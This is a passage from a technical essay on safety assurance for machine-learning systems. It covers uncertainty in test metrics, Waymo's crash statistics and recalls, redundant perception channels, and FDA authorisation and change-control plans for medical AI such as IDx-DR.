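Even with real images, a test result depends on the quality of the labels and on how well the images represent the road. Safety cases usually discuss doubts about both in words and leave the result unchanged. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton propose including these doubts in the calculation using subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that distinguishes "probably false" from "we don't know".

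In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability that one would give the claim without any evidence. The estimated probability is:

P = b + a × u

Test results convert easily into an opinion. For r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

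Suppose a detector's recall (the share of pedestrians it finds) must be at least 98 per cent. It finds 39,800 pedestrians and misses 200, so its measured recall is 99.5 per cent. With this much data, u is only 0.00005 and the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on recall is about 99.4 per cent, so the detector seems to pass easily.

Now suppose that an assessor has doubts about the labels and the choice of images, and trusts the test only to 98.5 per cent. In a simple version of the method, the assessor multiplies b and d by 0.985 and moves the rest to u:

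b = 0.9800, d = 0.0049, u = 0.0150

With a base rate of 0.5, the estimated recall falls to 0.9800 + 0.5 × 0.0150, or 98.76 per cent. This is still above the target, but the lower bound drops to about 96.9 per cent, so the assessor can no longer be confident that the detector passes. The 40,000 images now provide about as much evidence as 131 fully trusted images would. More images of the same kind would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from doubt about the test rather than from the test's size.

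Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute where Herd and Burton developed the method, gives a smaller example. A network finds 470 construction signs and misses 10, a recall of 98 per cent. A conservative estimate of recall is 96 per cent, which falls to about 95 per cent when the analysis accounts for further uncertainty. Herd and Burton found in their experiments that single-value estimates of common metrics tend to overstate a model's performance.

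The calculation is useful because it makes an assessor quantify a doubt and shows whether that doubt could change the decision. Its precision is misleading, though. Nobody measured the 98.5 per cent trust in the example, and the base rate is also a choice. The assessor could reasonably have started from a base rate of 0.9, since most trained detectors find most pedestrians. The estimate would then have been 99.4 per cent and the lower bound almost exactly 98 per cent. Burton and Herd concede that such quantitative methods depend on confidence values that are uncertain and subjective. An assessor should therefore ask for the result over a range of trust levels and base rates, and be wary of a pass that depends on one particular value.

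Subjective logic also can't correct for a doubt that nobody has raised. An analyst who trusted SMIRK's average miss rate slightly less because the test data might not be representative would still have overlooked the construction worker.

### Writing the counter-arguments into the case

The main criticism of safety cases is that a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look strong. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that supports each claim. A reviewer who follows the diagram then sees every claim connected to a document. SMIRK's case has all 34 documents that AMLAS requires, but it also has a limit that changes between the requirements and the results, and an average that hides a group of people the system often misses.

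Safety engineers have long known about this weakness. Burton and Herd describe a 2011 proposal by Hawkins and others to accompany each safety argument with a separate confidence argument. Engineers must use it to explain why the stated context is valid, why the evidence is trustworthy and why the conclusion follows from it, and to list the remaining doubts and explain why they are tolerable. AMLAS allows for confidence arguments about the context, but Paterson and colleagues leave them out of the scoping template to keep it clear, so the diagram doesn't show what an assessor most needs to question.

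Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires developers to look for reasons why their own argument could be wrong, called defeaters. The developers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. Goal Structuring Notation has a dialectic extension for the same purpose, which lets a reviewer attach a challenge to any claim or piece of evidence in the diagram.

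In SMIRK's case, a reviewer might challenge the claim about missed pedestrians on the grounds that the autoencoder rejects people whose clothes differ from those in the training data. The developers could not answer this with the average of 3.2 per cent. They would have to report the miss rate for each pedestrian figure, which would reveal the problem with the construction worker. They could then retrain the autoencoder, or exclude roadworks from the ODD and explain how the car would recognise them.

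Recording challenges works only if someone thinks of the right ones. A team can fill a safety case with objections it knows how to answer, making it look more thorough. The same team may also decide when an objection has been answered. Independent reviewers help, but SMIRK's 3 per cent limit was accepted despite independent verification.

Reviewers also need access to the underlying results. Anyone can challenge SMIRK's safety case because its developers published the counts for each group, including unfavorable ones. The industrial partners were so worried about liability, however, that the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study. A manufacturer selling a product has more to lose, so the assessor may be the only outsider who sees its results. A written list of objections is then most valuable if the assessor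 can add to it and demand the data needed to answer the objections.

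## Driverless taxis: evidence from miles driven

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has a record of driving in real traffic, which SMIRK's developers lacked. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The cars use learned models for perception and planning. No other aircraft or car system discussed so far has a comparable operating record.

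### What the safety case claims

Waymo's top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the standard calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in a given context. That definition sets no numerical limit. Carmakers also tend to deal with hazards one at a time, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks that remain, so a car could pass every check and still be too dangerous overall.

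Waymo divides hazards into three layers, which *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises. The architectural layer covers equipment faults, such as a failed sensor. The behavioural layer covers how the car drives when all its equipment works, and the in-service layer covers problems in running the taxi service, such as a stalled car blocking a fire engine. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each layer. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company called its analyses consistent with ISO 21448 but not dependent on it.

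Waymo then reviews its own case in a Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers work down from the top claim to judge whether the argument is reasonable, and up from the test results to judge whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also consider how the company puts both into practice. Reviewers working this way might have noticed that an average hid SMIRK's construction worker, but Waymo chooses both the criteria and the method of review.

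Waymo decides whether a software release is safe enough before using it to carry passengers. Its public data hub has no acceptance criteria or test results for individual releases, so outsiders have to judge the company largely by its crash record. Waymo uses that record to check its approval process afterward, not as proof that a release was ready.

### How far a car must drive without a crash

The limit of 3/n for n tests without an error, used earlier for images, has an equivalent for distance. Suppose that a certain kind of crash happens at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving d kilometres without one is:

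P(no crash) = e^(−rd)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, the car has to drive far enough that a system with rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a crash:

e^(−rd) = 0.05, so d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For a target of one collision per 3.85 million km, d is 3 × 3.85 million, or about 11.6 million km. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are about 437 million km, nearly 38 times d.

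The factor of 3 depends on the confidence level, which ISO 21448 doesn't fix. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard's example uses 67 per cent. At that level the car would need to drive only about 4.3 million km, but one in three systems that only just missed the target would pass.

A car whose true collision rate is half the target can also fail this test, since it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 11.6 million km without a collision. Developers can plan from the start to allow one collision, which raises the required distance to about 18.3 million km. They can't wait for a collision and then extend the test, because this gives a substandard system another chance to pass by luck, as Betschinske and colleagues show.

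For deaths, the distances are much longer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. It calls this a fatal-crash rate, but its figures count people killed. Showing a rate below that range with no fatal crash takes:

3 / (1.4 per 100 million miles) ≈ 214 million miles, or 3 / (1.1 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

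Waymo's total has just reached this distance, but that is not enough to show that its cars match the human death rate, because the test allows no fatal crashes and the data hub doesn't show how many of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It also advises against comparing its record with a national average, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Matching the average human driver is also a low standard, and showing a tenth of the human death rate would take at least 2.1 billion miles.

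### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Enough injuries have now occurred to compare Waymo's rate with the human benchmark. The table shows crashes per million miles through June 2026, regardless of fault. The confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, with the human benchmark taken as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
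| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The first row is based on three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The interval is wide because three is a small count, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

The benchmark comes from police records of passenger-car crashes on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They developed this method in peer-reviewed studies, the most recent of which, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than the benchmark,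 according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer figures use the same method but are the company's own updates.

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. These are the counts for crashes in which anyone reported an injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
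| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. The published counts don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, or whether it had braked unexpectedly.

One possible criticism of the benchmark is that it relies on a national estimate of unreported crashes, which may not fit every city. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

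The choice of cities affects the result about as much. Waymo's injury rate is similar in every city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Leaving out San Francisco lowers the overall reduction from 82 to about 73 per cent, so the 82 per cent figure is not a good estimate for quieter cities.

The average driver is also a low benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and included a benchmark of newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims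 than those newer cars, and 92 per cent fewer than drivers overall. The lack of modern equipment in older cars therefore explains little of the difference.

Waymo's empty cars can't explain much of the fall in injury crashes. Some of its cars have nobody inside to hurt, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent.

Simpler comparisons can be badly misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the American rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. This similarity is poor evidence that automation hardly helps, because the paper's database includes near misses and software anomalies, and the paper divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. The human rate also counts crashes, whereas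 a fleet operator counts its own vehicles in crashes, and an average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

Researchers without mileage data can still test part of the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among all companies that report driverless crashes to the federal government. If intersection crashes fall more steeply than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The study's findings agree with Waymo's on this. However, it uses the same federal reports as Waymo's and can't show whether the total number of crashes fell.

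Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than local human drivers do. The exact percentage reduction is less certain, and the result covers surface streets in cities without much snow.

### Faults that the crash rates did not show

In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six cases. Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025 and issued a recall the next month. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents known to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, happened after the fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo said it had received no citations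 since March.

Crash rates don't include incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Even if the fault had seriously injured one child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from three to four and the reduction would have dropped from 95 to 93 per cent, so nobody looking at the total would have noticed a problem with school buses.

Another fault involved road works. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026). Further incidents led California to bar the cars from its freeways in November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles.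 Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced that recall.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these freeway events. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so a crash there would not have changed the published reduction.

Waymo also recalled its software over its handling of intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

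These faults are compatible with the injury statistics, because a service can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle school buses worse than nearly any sober adult. Regulators found the faults by counting violations of specific rules, and a safety case needs such counts alongside the crash rate. Violation counts also become available much sooner, since a car may illegally pass many buses before it hits anyone.

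### Redundant channels

A developer whose cars haven't yet driven hundreds of millions of miles can try to prove that the parts are safe instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Separate channels, each using one kind of sensor, check whether the car is violating a safety constraint. If two or more channels find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. Requiring two channels to agree protects against an error in one of them, whether it misses an obstacle or detects one that isn't there.

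With three channels, each with probability p of missing an obstacle in a given kilometre, the vote fails when at least two miss. If their failures are independent:

P(system failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

For the whole system to fail no more than once in 3.85 million km, each channel can then fail about once in 3,400 km. Testing three channels requires slightly more confidence in each one, which raises the test distance from 3 to about 4.1 times the distance per failure. Each channel therefore needs about 14,000 km of testing, compared with 11.6 million km if the system is tested as a whole.

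This reduction in testing depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If 1 per cent of a channel's failures also affect another channel, for example because heavy spray blinds both sensors, the system fails about once in 310,000 km, 12 times as often as the target allows. A 14,000 km test would include about four failures per channel, probably too few to reveal the overlap.

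Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether neural networks make independent mistakes. They gave the networks different training data and designs, but even the most diverse ones had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. For two networks with the same failure probability p and correlation ρ:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two networks each fail with probability p and their failures have a correlation of 0.60, the probability that both fail is about 0.6p when p is small. The second network therefore prevents only 40 per cent of the first one's failures. Using different simulated sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to make joint failures as rare as they would be if the networks failed independently. The networks classified small benchmark images, so 0.60 is not an estimate of the correlation between camera and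 radar failures in a real car.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) requires only approximate independence and still cuts the data needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from about 10⁹ examples to 10⁵. Developers then have to prove that the dependence stays within the stated limit. Berk et al. (2017) use a more realistic model of perception errors that includes shared environmental effects.

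In BMW's framework, voting among redundant channels reduces the miles of testing but not the rigor required in developing each channel. ISO 26262 allows developers to build redundant channels less rigorously only if each one meets the original safety requirement by itself. Perception is too uncertain to guarantee this, so BMW's engineers have to develop each channel to the original level.

### Extrapolating from near misses

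Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a set of measurements. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels. Road-safety researchers can use it to estimate crash rates from near misses, which are much more frequent than crashes.

Suppose a developer records every encounter in which the time to collision falls below one second. Let Y be how far below one second it falls, so that Y = 1 means a crash. The theory gives a general formula for the tail:

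P(Y ≥ y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical depth of a near miss, and ξ sets how quickly extreme cases become rare. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

If a car has 1,000 near misses in a million kilometres, with σ = 0.1 seconds and ξ = 0, the share that end in a crash is e^(−10), or 0.0045 per cent, which is one crash in about 22 million km. Demonstrating the same rate by driving without a crash would take 66 million km, so the method seems to reduce the driving needed by more than 98 per cent.

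But the estimate is extremely sensitive to ξ. It is one crash in 3.3 million km if ξ = 0.05, and one in about a billion km if ξ = −0.05. A sample of 1,000 near misses can't rule out either value, so a developer who reported only the middle estimate would make the result look more precise than it is.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This holds for a car that brakes late for pedestrians, which produces a series of near misses and eventually perhaps a crash. But learned perception makes it a serious possibility that a car will not detect a pedestrian at all. Its own records may then contain no warning, because it never calculated a time to collision.

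In a paper on certification, Koopman, Hierons and colleagues listed extreme value theory as a promising new research area. Betschinske and colleagues think its effect on test distance is easy to quantify, but they rate its validity anywhere from poor to good. They also conclude that no alternative can fully replace road testing.

### What a crash rate says about the learned component

Waymo's record measures the performance of a whole service, which depends on the sensors, the choice of streets, the behaviour of other drivers and the staff who help the cars remotely, as well as on the neural networks. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregator's summary, describes a car that stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote assistant wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, a better network would not have prevented the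 violation.

Conversely, a taxi service could be safe with a mediocre pedestrian detector if lidar and cautious planning compensated for it. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar, insist that safety is a property of the system and that developers should describe a component only in terms of its performance. A carmaker that put Waymo's detector in a car with fewer sensors could therefore not claim Waymo's crash rate.

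Measuring the perception component directly would be prohibitively expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues start from Germany's rate of one road death per 250 million km driven. They multiply this distance by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because people expect more of machines, and by 2 because other faults also cause deaths, which gives 15 billion km. With one labelled image every ten metres, a test would need 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.16 trillion to label, or a third of Germany's annual economic output. This is their best case, although the safety factors are their own assumptions.

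Developers can also test components on smaller samples and calculate the vehicle's safety from the results. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) specifies that testers must not use the car's own sensors to decide which images to sample. If they examined only moments when the car detected an obstacle nearby, they would leave out the obstacles it had missed.

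### What survives a software update

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases, and the company usually analyses them together. It argues that researchers do the same for other safety technologies, and that splitting the data into smaller groups would make the results less certain. Both points are fair, but the combined results average over past releases, so they don't directly measure the safety of the software now in use.

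Waymo's recent mileage indicates how much evidence it could gather on a single software release. The company had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months, or nearly 17 million a month. A release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a rate below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. The fleet could drive that far in a month if every car used the same release. To show a lower rate of deaths than the national rates used earlier, the company would have to leave the software unchanged for 13 to 16 months.

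Developers could instead argue that a reliable approval process has produced good releases so far and will probably produce another. The sample size for that argument is the number of releases, not miles. If 30 releases had all been safer than human drivers, the same rule of three would show only that fewer than about 10 per cent of releases from that process are less safe than human drivers.

After a software update, old evidence remains useful for anything the update doesn't change, such as the sensors' failure rates or the accuracy of the human benchmark. Participants in a seminar summarised by Troubitsyna and colleagues proposed using the safety case as a starting belief and revising it with road data. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can shift behaviour considerably, and that there is no standard method for deciding how much belief to carry over. Without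 one, a cautious assessor would give miles driven before the update little weight for any behaviour it could affect.

The seminar's participants also saw that a manufacturer could abuse updates by saying after a crash that the next version fixes the fault, then leaving the crash out of the statistics while still counting all the miles driven before it. The school-bus recall shows the danger, since most of the known violations came after the fix. A crash should stay in the record until the new version has shown, in enough similar encounters, that the fault is gone. Medical regulators let manufacturers agree in advance on how they will test such changes.

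### End-to-end driving networks

In a conventional driverless car, one program identifies the objects around the car and another plans a path between them. An end-to-end network is a single learned model that turns sensor data into a path or steering command. Developers can train it on human driving without first deciding which objects it must recognise.

An end-to-end network removes the point at which safety engineers usually test perception. If a car with separate perception and planning software passes a school bus, engineers can check whether it failed to detect the extended stop sign or detected it and planned badly. They can then correct the faulty part and test it separately. An end-to-end network may have no output that corresponds to "stop sign detected". Some designs add such an output, but the developers then have to show that the network uses it when driving.

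The redundancy calculation is also no longer valid if camera, lidar and radar data all enter the same network, because voting requires separate channels. Retraining the network to stop for buses may change how it approaches roundabouts, so developers would have to repeat all their other tests. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a trade-off between designs people can explain and the performance of an end-to-end system.

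Single networks have an advantage for assurance because developers don't have to work out what detection rate would produce an acceptable crash rate. SMIRK's developers skipped that step by borrowing their threshold. With a single network, testers can measure the driving directly, for example by counting collisions per mile or correct stops per hundred school buses. A lidar guard such as Perception Simplex could also still brake for solid obstacles.

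End-to-end designs give the developer less evidence from individual components, so the safety argument depends more on miles driven. That argument is also harder to maintain, because each retraining can affect every behaviour that the earlier miles tested.

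## Medical devices: approval and later updates of learned software

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first medical AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the program prompts for new pictures if the quality is too poor. Within seconds, it reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who do should see an eye specialist, and the others should be tested again in a year.

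### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR in the setting where clinics would use it, enrolling 900 people with diabetes at 10 American primary-care sites. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training.

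Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retinas to measure their thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the program's answers. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from the company until the data were final. Daedalean's landing study had no such independent test.

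The program and the readers both produced a result for 819 participants.

| Readers' finding | Program detected disease | Program detected none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 of 198. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 556 of 621. Abràmoff and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate sensitivity at 87.2 per cent and specificity at 90.7 per cent. The specificity estimate corrects for the extra high-risk patients the team recruited to get enough cases of disease.

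The measured sensitivity and specificity exceeded the trial's targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent, but the formal tests only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85 per cent target.

Most of the cases the program missed were less urgent. Readers who graded the photographs found sight-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the program detected 37 of them. When patients with swelling visible only on the thickness scan are included, it detected 47 of 51. Another 33 people got no result because their images were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic can send such patients to a specialist, but it should not count them as screened.

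Annual testing gives the program another chance to detect disease it missed. If misses were independent, it would miss the same patient two years in a row only about 1.6 per cent of the time. They are not independent, because the program may miss the same faint damage again, although the disease also becomes easier to detect as it gets worse.

### What happened after authorisation

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points more than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a lower figure in the clinics. One reason was that the trial set a stricter standard, because its readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program did. Inexperienced operators also took worse photographs, and the patients were less selected.

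*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the maker's statement that more than 1,000 clinics have LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR). This is evidence that clinics have adopted the program, but not that it is accurate. In routine use, specialists find false alarms when they examine the patients the program refers, but nobody counts the cases it misses because patients with a negative result normally get no expert examination.

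*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt, a rival system, found 95.7 per cent of the cases that needed referral in a much larger test, which covered 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme. The paper also describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent. Completion matters as much as accuracy because fewer than half of American patients have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend.

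None of this shows how accurate a different product would be, or even the same product with a different camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker of LumineticsCore ran at eight primary-care sites in 2023 for a revised version with a cheaper handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another rival product, with more than 1,200 patients.

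### The FDA's routes to market

The route depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. IDx-DR took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Makers of later devices can often use the 510(k) route and show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

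The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page listed 1,614 authorised products after its update of 4 September 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs. Of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, 76 per cent were for radiology. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency identifies devices by AI-related terms in their public summaries. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total and adds that no listed device uses generative AI.

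### Agreeing on changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily have such an effect. With a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device, the maker can carry out the changes listed in the plan without a new submission for each one. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

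The FDA explained the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, dated August 2025, keeps the same three-part plan and covers all three routes to market. The parts are:

- A description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
- A modification protocol, which specifies the data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure for each change.
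- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of camera, and improving performance in a patient group that the authorisation already covers. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA recommends keeping the list of changes short and specific, because it must judge them before they are made.

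As the FDA describes the process, a retrained model goes through these steps:

1. The maker collects new data and keeps the test set away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
2. Developers retrain only the parts of the model that the plan allows them to change.
3. Testers compare the new model with both the original version and the latest one, using the pass marks in the plan.
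4. If the model fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan.
5. If the model passes, the maker releases it, updates the labelling, tells users what has changed and monitors the results.

Comparing each model with the original prevents a slow decline. Suppose a plan tolerates a loss of up to 3 points of sensitivity, and each of five updates is 2 points worse than the one before. Every update would pass if compared with its predecessor, but the last would be 10 points worse than the device the FDA approved. The scheme is weaker in allowing makers to repeat a failed test, because a maker who looks hard enough for an unrelated cause of the failure may get another chance to pass by luck.

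The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change the maker can make under its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing too much sensitivity | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients |
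| Ventilator advice | Retraining for one group of patients, tested as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity, use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example is the strictest, because the change itself is on the list and only the test differs. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves in service, but it advises makers to set firm limits on such updates. Aviation's draft standard excludes these models.

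### A retrained model that gets worse for one group

Suppose a manufacturer retrains an eye-screening model and tests both versions on 1,000 people with retinopathy, 100 of whom also have cataracts, which cloud the lens.

| Patients with retinopathy | Number | Found by the old model | Found by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cataracts | 900 | 783 (87%) | 828 (92%) |
| With cataracts | 100 | 85 (85%) | 70 (70%) |
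| All | 1,000 | 868 (86.8%) | 898 (89.8%) |

The new model finds 30 more patients overall, but among people with cataracts it misses twice as many as before. The maker can release it if the plan sets a pass mark only for overall sensitivity. If the plan also prohibits a drop of more than 5 points in any group's sensitivity, the model fails and the old one stays in use. The maker could retrain with more images of eyes with cataracts, or keep the old model for those patients if the plan already allows that.

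The FDA asks makers which high-risk groups they will evaluate, but it doesn't set a maximum loss. A loss is also hard to detect in a trial of ordinary size. About a tenth of the participants whom Abràmoff and colleagues analysed had clouded or ungradable lenses, which suggests that about 20 people in this group had retinopathy. The old model would find 17 of them and the new one 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed no significant effect of race, sex or lens condition on sensitivity, but it could have missed a large one.

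When both models examine the same patients, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of patients with the disease, and d is the share of them on whom the models disagree. If d is 10 per cent, a margin of 5 points requires about 154 people who have both retinopathy and cataracts. If a fifth of diabetes patients have retinopathy and a tenth of those also have cataracts, the maker would have to screen about 7,700 diabetes patients to find that many, unless it recruited from eye clinics.

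### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds a network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system uses the original model. Some of the researchers work for the maker.

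The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent, which amounts to three more cases found and three fewer false alarms. The improvement could be due to chance, but the plan required only that the new version meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and not be much worse than the first version. The new version was clearly above the thresholds the team tested it against, 30 per cent for sensitivity and 80 per cent for specificity, and it easily passed the comparison with the first version.

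The pass mark for that comparison was generous, though. The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to 10 percentage points, which for a device with 41 per cent sensitivity is almost a quarter of the cases it finds. The same 300 patients had been used to test the first version, so the result doesn't show how the device performs at new hospitals. Although the protocol called for a check that no group of patients did worse, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their group comparisons as exploratory and too small to support specific claims. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases.

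Fibresolve's first version also performed worse on new patients. Its sensitivity was 67 per cent on the developers' validation data, but 41 per cent on the 300 patients and 55 per cent on those with the thin-slice scans the developers designed it for.

Most devices still have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7 per cent) had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

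### Monitoring after approval

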